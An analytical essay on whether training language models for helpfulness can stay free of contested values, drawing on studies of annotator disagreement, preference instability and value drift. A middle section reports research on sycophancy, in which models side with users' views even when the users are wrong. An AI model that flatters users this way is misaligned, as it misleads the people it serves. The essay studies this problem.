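Accuracy is the easiest standard to apply because the facts determine whether each sentence is true. An annotator needs only the figures to reject "Everyone can drive after 7 hours."

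Giving an accurate answer gets harder if the user wants a single number. The most accurate number is 7 hours if that means the smallest average error, 9 if it means the smallest average squared error, and 12 if being an hour too early counts as twice as bad as being an hour too late. Johnson makes the general point that there is "no such thing as accuracy neat". The assistant avoided the problem by giving both numbers, but this made the answer longer, and whether the extra length was worthwhile depends on the other standards.

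**Relevance** depends on what the user is trying to do. The sentence about alcohol is relevant to someone who has wine with dinner but not to someone who never drinks. A delivery driver might want to know about a pill that wears off sooner. Once an annotator knows the user's aim, whether a sentence serves it is mostly a factual question. If the user hasn't stated an aim, the annotator has to assume one.

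**Completeness** leaves the most room for choice. A medicine's leaflet may list forty side effects, and hardly any user wants all of them, so a complete answer has to mean one that includes everything important enough to people's lives. Without its second sentence, the answer would still be accurate, relevant and clear, but the omission would mostly endanger women. Nearly everyone who knew about the difference would want that sentence included. They would agree less about whether to mention a reaction that affects one person in 5,000, because every added sentence makes readers more likely to miss the others.

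**Clarity** can conceal a value choice. "Fit to drive" has no sharp boundary, so the answer "7 hours" depends on someone's decision about how much drowsiness is acceptable. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how language models settle on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, as when a parent asks whether a film is "appropriate" for a child. "Yes, it's fine for a nine-year-old" is clearer than an answer that deals separately with violence, swearing and religion. An annotator who rewards clarity may well prefer it, even though it replaces the parent's own judgement about what a child needs protecting from. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "normative smuggling" for cases where a model replaces the user's criteria with its own and the result looks neutral. They accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful.

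The standards also conflict, as Kuhn recognized with his own list. For example, the figure for women makes the answer about the pill more complete but slightly less simple. Annotators who judge only quality can reject answers that are false, garbled or off topic without taking any moral view. These standards help them much less when both answers are good, and preference tuning often depends on such comparisons.

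### Answers that a machine can check

The case for value-freedom looks strongest where no annotator has to compare answers. A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof, and a unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a developer gives the model a reward of 1 if its answer passes such a check and 0 if it fails. Whether a proof passes depends on logic alone, so people with different religions and politics will get the same result. Someone could still repeat Longino's question and ask why correctness deserves a reward, but a user who asks for a proof has already given a reason, since an incorrect proof would not meet the request.

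The checker gives every passing answer the same reward, however much those answers differ in other ways. Take two passing answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a request $x$. In the exact solution for the trained model $\pi^*$, the rewards cancel:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

If the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ was three times as likely to write an unreadable proof as a readable one, the trained model will be too. The values that shaped the starting model therefore still determine which correct answer a user is likely to see.

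The limits of automated checking may not matter much for proofs, since the main purpose of a proof is to establish the theorem. Even so, a proof checker can't verify that the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant, or that the theorem was worth proving. These limits matter more for code. An online shop's software can pass every test and still expose customers' addresses if nobody wrote a test for that. Whoever writes the tests decides which failures count. Software that tracks employees' movements can also pass all its tests, but that doesn't show that anyone should have written it.

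A large and useful class of judgements is therefore value-free. Training only on correct answers might still shift a model's politics, but that would count against non-interference rather than value-freedom. It is hard to see how the class could include the headache case, because even if a program enforced the two-day rule for recommending a doctor, the rule would still reflect its author's values.

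### "Helpful" as a mixed claim

Even if someone knew exactly what would happen to the user with the headache after each answer, choosing the more helpful one would require a value judgement. Suppose the user would stay at home after answer A, recover in two days and worry the whole time, but would see a doctor after answer B, lose an afternoon's pay and sleep well. This certainty would remove any inductive risk, but someone would still have to judge whether the peace of mind was worth the afternoon's pay.

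In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls claims of this kind "mixed claims". A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. One example is that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Some psychologists measure well-being by the balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, some by people's satisfaction with their lives, and some by how well people function, including their competence and relationships. A commuter who loves her job might be miserable every morning and still be satisfied with her life, so the claim could hold on one measure and fail on another. Alexandrova points out that better evidence wouldn't remove the value judgement, because that judgement is part of what "well-being" means.

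"Adding warning signs makes an answer more helpful" has the same form. Researchers could test it only after someone had said what counts as help. "Seven in ten annotators chose A" is an ordinary empirical claim, of the kind reward models are trained to predict. A developer who calls the high-scoring answers helpful is making a mixed claim, and collecting more votes can't justify the step from the empirical claim to the mixed one.

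The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that social scientists could keep such values separate from their work. He distinguished appraising, which means endorsing an ideal and judging things by it, from estimating, which means measuring how closely something fits an ideal that one need not endorse. A developer might define the most helpful answer as the one that lets the user finish a task in the fewest minutes, and ask annotators to estimate the minutes. The annotators' work would then be close to value-free. The developer's choice of measure would still depend on values, since a teacher who wanted pupils to learn the method would choose a different one. But an explicit definition helps keep that choice separate from the annotators' estimates.

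Alexandrova opposes rewriting all mixed claims as value-free ones. She wants researchers to state their value assumptions openly, check whether those assumptions hold up across disagreements, and consult the people concerned. *Can the science of well-being be value free?* likewise bases the science's legitimacy on openness and inclusion, not on finding the one true account of well-being.

Her check suggests that a developer could test for agreement by ranking the same answers under several definitions of "helpful" and seeing which rankings change. The correct answer to 17 × 24 should rank first under all of them, and so should "call an ambulance" for crushing chest pain. The two headache answers would probably switch order.

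### What users ask for, would want and need

Suppose a user sends an assistant the first chapter of a novel and writes, "I'm giving up my job to finish this. Isn't it good?" The chapter is dull. If helping means giving people what they ask for, the assistant should say yes. If helping means giving them what they would want on reflection, the assistant should probably give an honest opinion. If helping means doing what is good for them, the assistant might advise keeping the job, or it might encourage them, since harsh criticism may lead a beginner to give up something that would have made their life better.

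Gabriel lists these meanings as separate targets, but an annotator who has to pick the "more helpful" answer gets no such list. This makes no difference for a sum, because all the meanings favour the correct answer. Each meaning has its own problem when applied to the novel. For example, if helping means giving people what they ask for, flattery counts as help.

Reflection is a more attractive standard, but it may not give a definite result. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) regard informed preferences as only a partial solution, because people's preferences change not only when they learn new facts but also when they adapt to what is available to them or deliberately take up a new way of life. The user might finish the novel and come to care more about writing than about a salary, or keep the job and come to care more about security, and in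 either case could look back and approve of the choice.

Doing what is good for the user requires a view of well-being, and informed people disagree about what that is. It may also mean overriding the user's request, which many people would reject even if the assistant's judgment were right.

### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Developers can appear to avoid this choice by recording which answer people prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference leaves out people's reasons and so can't adequately stand in for a value. Philosophers call "helpful" a thick concept because someone who calls a reply helpful is both describing it and approving of it. They have to work out what the user is trying to achieve and whether the reply brings it closer.

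A vote for one answer is also ambiguous. It could mean that the annotator would choose that answer, enjoyed reading it, or judged it better all things considered. An annotator might enjoy the warm reply to the novelist and still think the blunt one is better.

Turning preferences into scores creates a further problem, because any two scores can be compared but some options may not be comparable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom. That person may think neither option is better without thinking they are equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher income in one country would decide the choice, but it may well not. An annotator who sees two answers this way can at most mark a tie, and the reward model then learns to score them as equally good.

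Preferences are still useful despite these objections. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing mathematics homework, because people are usually willing to trade quality against cost there. They also note that annotators mostly judge how good an answer is of its kind, such as how well it follows instructions. The mistake is to treat these judgements as a guide to what is good for the user in general. They would rather align an assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, under standards that everyone affected has negotiated. "Good assistant" is another thick concept, so their proposal still involves a value judgement, but one that people can openly discuss.

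Alignment researchers have mostly not had this discussion in print. Most of the papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed treat preferences as a proxy for values, and 91% don't say whose values they mean. The sample somewhat exaggerates the reliance on preferences, because every paper in it cites at least one of four well-known works closely tied to training on human preferences. Smart and colleagues also report that 66% of the papers describe values thinly, but that figure deserves little weight because pairs of reviewers agreed on this question only 53% of the time.

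### Sycophancy

The meanings of "helpful" differ most visibly in sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to tell users what they like to hear. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 11 models that took whichever side the user took in a moral conflict in 48% of cases. If two flatmates quarrelled and each asked such a model who was right, it could tell each of them that they were. Both might rate their answers as helpful without having learned anything about the quarrel.

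Much of the flattery in some language models comes from pretraining and from the example answers that developers choose for supervised fine-tuning. Researchers often blame a later stage, preference tuning, on the theory that annotators reward flattery. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this theory in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three measures of sycophancy on three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Before preference tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after it. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

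Two of the families had a final stage of training with verifiable rewards. In one, OLMo 3, the model sided with users' stated opinions 81.8% of the time before this stage and 93.5% after it. The other five comparisons ranged from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 4.1, so the jump may be specific to one model and one test. Still, it is a reason not to assume that training leaves unscored behaviour unchanged.

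Written rubrics can make a model more sycophantic too. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, since an assistant should agree with a user who is right. They asked a language model to write rubrics for appealing values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric favoured answers to users that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

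Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained a small model under rubrics that stressed each of 20 values, and under matching rubrics that stressed the opposite. The rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the rubric stressed the value and 36.9% when it stressed the opposite, and it was higher with the value for all 20. The effect is modest, and the researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to produce it. Another 20 values, picked at random, gave mixed results. The wording of the rubrics is more troubling than the size of the effect, because nearly everyone wants an assistant to be supportive, but many would object to the rubric that stressed supportiveness if they read it.

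Human annotators favour agreeable answers less than the usual theory supposes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human comparisons and calculated how much more often annotators preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's early data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on models' answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which gathered judgements from annotators in five countries. Some of this preference is reasonable, since the gap was above 14 points in both of the first two sets when users made correct factual claims.

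The sets differ most where the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Chatbot Arena's voters still favoured the more agreeable answer, by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one, by 2.3. Deciding that a user is wrong about such a matter requires a value judgement, so these figures are less reliable than those for factual claims. Some of the difference may arise because the sets contain different requests and answers from different models, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that part of it comes from how people understood their task. A visitor to Chatbot Arena may vote for the answer they like, while an annotator on a project about diverse values may think harder about which answer is right.

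## What disagreement between annotators shows

Disagreement between annotators counts against the agreement version of the separation claim only when informed people disagree because of their values. Testing that version therefore requires finding out why annotators chose different answers.

### What annotators split over

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why annotators disagreed in two datasets made up mostly of real users' requests. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and said whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred each annotator's preference from the scores. They counted a pair as split if annotators preferred different answers and at least one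 had more than a slight preference. Annotators split on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers also report weighted kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Large differences between ratings lower it more than small ones. It was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both fairly low. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators thought one answer was significantly better and others thought the other was significantly better.

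The researchers then read samples of the split pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of the split | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (describe one, or act like one?) | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Whether to give a gold or silver necklace, in 53 words or 356 | 38% | 44% |
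| Format | Two styles of hot pot, compared in a list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | A recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| The model's abilities | A garbled sum that one answer calls impossible to evaluate | 4% | 4% |
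| Answering or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | A question that assumes Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The table gives some support to the view that helpfulness training can be separated from contested value choices. Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and preferences about length are usually a matter of taste. Disagreements over unclear requests should mostly disappear once the user explains what they meant.

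Refusals are more value-laden, because people who disagree about them often disagree about which harms matter and how much to trust the user. In MultiPref, 20% to 41% of the splits involved safety, whether to refuse or how to refuse, depending on how much these categories overlap. That is roughly 8% to 16% of all pairs, compared with about 1% in HelpSteer2. MultiPref includes requests from Anthropic's harmlessness data, many of which crowdworkers wrote to provoke bad behaviour, so the gap is probably due more to the requests than to the annotators.

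These figures may still understate the role of values. The researchers inferred the causes from the text, and they agreed only moderately with one another when they checked their labels. Their list has no category for disagreement about how much risk is acceptable. If annotators had split over the two headache answers, the researchers might well have labeled the cause as length, even though answer A is longer because it lists the warning signs.

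### Whether annotators would choose the same answer again

Annotators can disagree because of errors, unstable preferences, tastes or values. An annotator has made an error if she would change her choice once someone pointed out what she had missed. Her preference is unstable if she would choose differently next week without having learned anything new. Tastes and values both last, but she thinks people who choose differently are wrong only when her choice rests on a value.

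*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, similarly distinguishes random from systematic variation. Errors and unstable preferences are mostly random, so asking the same person twice should expose many of them, while answers that reflect tastes and values should stay the same.

Some errors come from how people read. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, so participants had to uncover the words with a mouse. Three people judged each pair. They often skipped the later parts of answers, and an annotator who did this with answer A might never see the warning signs. Participants agreed more when they reread an answer, and less when they took a long time or moved repeatedly between the texts. Taking a long time and switching between texts look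 more like signs of hesitation than of conviction.

Few studies ask annotators to judge the same pair of answers twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The answers were to questions the participants had once asked ChatGPT themselves, so the participants had more reason than most hired annotators to have a real preference.

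A simple model shows how much disagreement this instability could cause. Suppose everyone has a settled preference about each pair but reports it correctly only with probability $q$, independently each time. The probability of making the same choice twice is

$$q^2+(1-q)^2$$

which equals 0.68 when $q$ is 0.8. Two people with identical settled preferences would then agree with *each other* only 68% of the time. OpenAI's training annotators agreed about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Instability alone could therefore explain most of the disagreement in those projects, even if nobody's tastes or values differed.

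Seventy-five comparisons are too few to establish that it does. Even if all 75 were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 77%, and comparisons by the same person aren't independent. But the possibility also affects the table of causes, because someone who reads a split pair can see that one answer is longer, but not whether the annotator who chose it would choose it again.

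*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. It draws on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Some seemed to have no opinion and to answer just to be cooperative.

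*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes ratings from 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who talked with 21 language models and scored the replies from 1 to 100. One participant greeted a model with "Hello" on three occasions and rated the same friendly reply 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a participant had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 of these the participant had no real preference to measure. That share is a poor guide to ratings in general, because they had picked the cases for being inconsistent. In another 14, the participant seemed to have constructed a preference on the spot. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive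 the second.

An unstable preference can therefore still involve values. An annotator who wavers between the two headache answers may care about both reassurance and caution. But her wavering doesn't show that informed people disagree with each other.

Instability may not average out either. In a second dataset, in which people rated how harmful requests were, the less consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests. A developer who drops unreliable annotators could make the assistant more cautious without intending to.

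Repeating a question won't reveal that annotators understand "helpful" differently if each applies their own meaning consistently. One may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a fault in the question, which clearer instructions might correct. But for a request like the novelist's, whoever wrote the clearer instructions would be making a value choice.

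### Differences within countries

The people in PRISM mostly agreed about which broad qualities matter. Before their conversations, they rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little spread. Value alignment averaged 54, and its ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26.

This is only mildly encouraging for the agreement version, because people who all want a helpful assistant can mean different things by "helpful". The ratings for value alignment also suggest that people disagree about whether an assistant should reflect anyone's values at all. A company that promises to keep values out of its assistant would please some of these participants and disappoint others.

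Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested what people choose when answers to everyday requests, such as those about travel or help with writing, do express different values. They surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each request, participants chose among a balanced answer, two answers leaning in opposite directions, and a language model's default answer.

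Most of the answers differed along two dimensions that political scientists use to compare cultures. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. The researchers illustrate the first with a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply offers comfort based on the user's faith, and another says that healing takes time.

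In all five countries the typical participant was near the middle, but many people leaned each way on both dimensions. Knowing a user's country therefore doesn't settle which answer they would prefer. The researchers also collected answers from 21 language models, and in English nearly all of these leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of participants had preferences within the range the models covered.

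The survey provides good evidence that people's values affect which answers they prefer, even for ordinary requests. It can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers wrote the answers to differ in values. A grieving believer who prefers the religious reply may be happy for an atheist to get the secular one. In that case the two users' preferences are more like tastes, and an assistant that knows who is asking can satisfy both. They conflict when the assistant doesn't know and has to give everyone the same default.

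People who disagree about which answer is best may still find several acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge three answers to each of 107 requests about local matters. Three people judged the answers to each request, marking each one acceptable or not rather than picking a winner. For 79% of the requests, at least two of the three people accepted more than one answer. Training on a single winner would discard the other acceptable answers.

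The 79% mainly reflects how readily participants accepted answers. They accepted about 65% of all the answers, and if they had done so at random, around 80% of the requests would have had more than one answer with majority support. Some of their written reasons did show different cultural or practical outlooks, but the percentage can't establish such differences.

Tolerance still matters for the agreement version, which requires values that nearly everyone shares. Two parents might choose different answers about whether a nine-year-old may walk to school alone, while each accepts the other's choice as reasonable. Neither would have much of a complaint if the assistant gave the answer they ranked second. But Chua and colleagues set a weaker standard, because with a majority of two out of three, the third person may find the answer unacceptable.

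### How a split disappears in training

As the seven-to-three vote on the headache showed, training can turn a majority into near-unanimity when $\beta$, the price of moving away from the starting model, is low. A narrower split disappears in the same way. If 60% of annotators prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, the best-fitting gap between the scores is $\ln(0.6/0.4)=\ln 1.5$, or about 0.405. With even starting odds and $\beta$ at 0.1, the trained model's odds are

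$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)}=e^{0.405/0.1}=1.5^{10}\approx 58$$

If training found the exact optimum, users would get A about 98 times in 100 and B about twice. Even a 51 to 49 split would become about 60 to 40.

The 40% of annotators who voted against answer A may have skipped the end of it, changed their minds since last week, wanted a shorter reply, or thought A was reckless. Training on the votes alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

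Many developers remove the split even earlier by keeping only the majority's choice, which turns 60 to 40 into 100 to 0. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs on which annotators disagreed most. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger effort, which produced 26 million pairs. In its first stage, language models labeled how objective and how controversial each comparison was and drafted a guideline for judging it, and people checked a small share of the results. The reward model then learned from one winner per pair, so training could treat a controversial comparison the same way as one with an objectively correct answer.

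Keeping all the votes doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority choices and others on every annotator's choice. Both kinds scored the two answers in a pair about as far apart when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed. When the researchers used the size of this gap to guess which pairs had divided annotators, they did slightly worse than chance. One likely reason is that a reward model learns patterns across thousands of requests. If people usually prefer longer answers, it may score a longer answer much higher even for a request where people disagree about length.

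AI judges also tend to pick a winner where people disagree. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested picked a winner for 74% of the pairs on which annotators split and 73% of the pairs with high agreement. Where people had split over whether to answer or refuse, it preferred the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who replaced annotators with this judge would favour one side of a value-laden dispute, perhaps without noticing the dispute.

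### Whose ratings, and how developers combine them

The annotators' backgrounds can also change the trained model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers to requests about gender. They rated each answer on five qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, and some were crude or insulting.

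Some groups judged the same answers differently. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants.

By contrast, gender, politics and ethnicity made no significant difference to ratings of helpfulness, although people aged 51 to 60 gave lower ratings than those aged 18 to 30. This supports the agreement version, because even on requests about gender, liberals and conservatives didn't differ detectably in what they found helpful. But the researchers defined helpfulness as clarity, completeness and relevance, and asked about toxicity and stereotypes separately. An annotator who has to give one overall verdict must combine all of these judgements. People within each group may also disagree about values, which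 a comparison between groups can't detect.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven fairly small language models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White and Black participants' ratings differed by about the same amount. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 points.

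Another language model produced these scores, and it matched human experts on 85% of a sample of 50 answers. If its standard for emotional awareness is closer to the liberals' than to the conservatives', models trained on liberals' ratings will score higher for that reason alone. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the choice of annotators changes a model than that one group's ratings make it more emotionally aware.

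How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. They measured toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared five ways of handling disagreement.

| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separately | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating, chosen at random | −0.146 |
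| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, which majority voting discards. But averaging hides who disagreed, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting may instead have done badly because each answer had about three raters using a five-point scale, so often no rating would have had a majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. The unanimous set was also small, because raters differed on about 85% of the answers.

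Whatever the explanation, switching from majority votes to separate ratings changed toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the effect of switching from men's ratings to women's. This is a problem for the containment version of the separation claim, because the handling of ties, like $\beta$, is a setting outsiders might never think to inspect.

### When annotators agree

Agreement between annotators can mislead as well. Suppose ten annotators come from a town where nearly every nine-year-old walks to school alone, and all ten prefer the answer that allows it. They have read carefully, know the accident figures, and would choose the same answer next week. Their agreement is perfect, but a parent from a town where people consider this neglectful could still reject the value behind it.

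Companies can produce this kind of agreement without meaning to. OpenAI chose its contractors partly for how often they agreed with its own researchers. This helps screen out careless people but may also screen out people with unusual values. Detailed instructions have a similar effect, since annotators who all follow the two-day rule for recommending a doctor will agree even if half of them think it is a bad rule.

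Even a question about a date can hide a disagreement of this kind. Chua and colleagues give the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A group of annotators from the peninsula might all choose 1957, but someone from Sabah might think this answer treats the peninsula's history as the whole country's.

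Annotators also can't disagree about answers they never see. Developers usually sample the answers for a comparison from one or more language models, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that such samples tend to express similar values. When they drew four answers to each everyday request, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% included one that leaned towards survival values. If all four replies to a grieving user are secular, a religious annotator has to choose a secular one, and her vote will look like agreement.

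The researchers also found a fairly simple way to get more varied answers. When they asked a single model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60% and 53%. They then used a judge model to pick whichever answer better fitted a given value, such as traditional values, and trained models on its choices. Models trained on ordinary samples fitted the chosen value hardly better than the original model did, while those trained on the more varied answers beat the original in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

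This weakens the support that the table of causes gives to defenders of separation. If language models mostly express the same outlook, their answers will differ mainly in length, format and style, and annotators will disagree about those. The low share of disagreements over values may then reflect the models that wrote the answers as much as the people who judged them.

Researchers could learn more by showing people answers that reflect different values, asking them to explain their choices and having them choose again later. Zhang, Milli and colleagues have done part of this in Community Alignment, a dataset in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests and annotators explained 44% of all the choices. One annotator praised an answer for its "measured advice and recognizing each child develops at their own pace". This comment could reflect a factual belief about children, which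 better evidence might change, or a conviction about how to raise them, which might persist whatever the evidence. To find out which, someone would have to ask the annotator what would change their mind.

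## Whether helpfulness data changes a model's stances

Helpfulness training could also change what a model says on subjects that its annotators never considered. A developer might collect arithmetic problems, recipes and medical questions, judge every comparison by values that nearly everyone shares, and still find that the assistant has become more favorable to immigration. According to the non-interference version of the separation claim, this doesn't happen.

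Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, ran the most direct test of this claim. They took questions that people around the world had asked models for the PRISM dataset and kept those that call for a judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", while excluding ones like "What is the current immigration rate?" They chose 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, religion and the death penalty. Before and after training, each model answered all 550 questions five times, and GPT-4o classified every answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. They then averaged the results to get the share of each stance on each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and agreed with 92%.

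### Example answers

Bhatia and colleagues took four pretrained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and used supervised fine-tuning to train each on one of two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote. Developers normally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

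Training the smallest model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 0.38. Nearly all of this increase came in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 but the supportive share by 0.15. The other three models followed the same general pattern. Non-interference, taken literally, is therefore false, since two ordinary datasets moved the same model to different stances.

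This happened because both datasets include some conversations about contested subjects, and the models picked up the stances in them. Among the examples closest to the test questions, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The experiment therefore shows that a developer who adopts a general-purpose dataset also adopts whatever stances it contains, not that recipes change a model's views on immigration.

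A developer could try to remove those examples, but this may not be enough. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than later stages such as reinforcement learning. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind reported that filtering out example answers that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. Political stances might be easier to filter out than the traits it studied, which included negative emotion and confusion about dates, but developers shouldn't assume so.

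### Why comparisons moved stances less

Bhatia and colleagues next applied preference tuning, using two popular sets of comparisons and three methods: direct preference optimization (DPO); proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard way to train a model against a reward model; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that does not use the starting model as a reference.

The paper concludes that preference tuning changes stances very little, but some of its figures show larger changes. The table gives the change in the supportive share after training on UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets.

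| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Action on climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

The largest of these changes is nearly twice the 0.15 that the researchers present as an effect of Alpaca. Preference tuning also lowered the neutral share in all nine cases, by 0.13 on average, a much smaller change than WildChat had produced.

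The researchers think the shifts were small because the two answers in a typical comparison express nearly the same values and differ mainly in length, tone or style. The Bradley–Terry formula explains why that would matter. Suppose, to simplify, that the reward model's score for an answer is its quality $q$ plus its stance $s$ multiplied by a weight $w$. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores:

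$$r(x,A)-r(x,B)=(q_A-q_B)+w\,(s_A-s_B)$$

If A and B take the same stance, the last term is zero whatever $w$ is, so the annotator's choice carries no information about $w$. Thousands of such comparisons can teach a reward model to prefer clear answers without teaching it to prefer supportive ones.

But stances can shift even if no annotator cares about them. If annotators prefer full answers to refusals, which count as neutral, the preferred answers will be a little less neutral than the rejected ones, and the reward model may learn a small penalty for neutrality. This could explain why the share of neutral responses kept falling. When Bhatia and colleagues sampled 500 of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced account.

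To test their explanation, the researchers had a language model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 requests. After DPO training on these pairs, the small Llama model's support for abortion rose by 0.84 when the supportive answers were preferred, and its opposition rose by 0.90 when the opposing answers were preferred. PPO training on the same pairs changed these shares by about 0.01. An appendix reports much larger effects of PPO on models that had first been trained on Alpaca, but it gives identical figures for two different models, so those results need checking.

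Preference tuning on existing datasets can also greatly affect how much a model goes along with its user. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested four families of open models after each stage of training. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1, a user's stated opinion raised the model's agreement by 19 points before DPO and by 42 points after it. Yang and colleagues found much smaller changes in sycophancy at this stage, so the effect seems to vary with the model and the test. A more agreeable model may express different stances to different users, which an average over neutrally worded questions would miss.

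### Lopsided opinions

Developers seldom know what mixture of opinions their data contain. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied the effect of changing that mixture. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree, and built eleven training sets for each pair of groups. The share of answers matching the first group's majority rose from 0% in the first set to 100% in the last, in steps of 10 percentage points.

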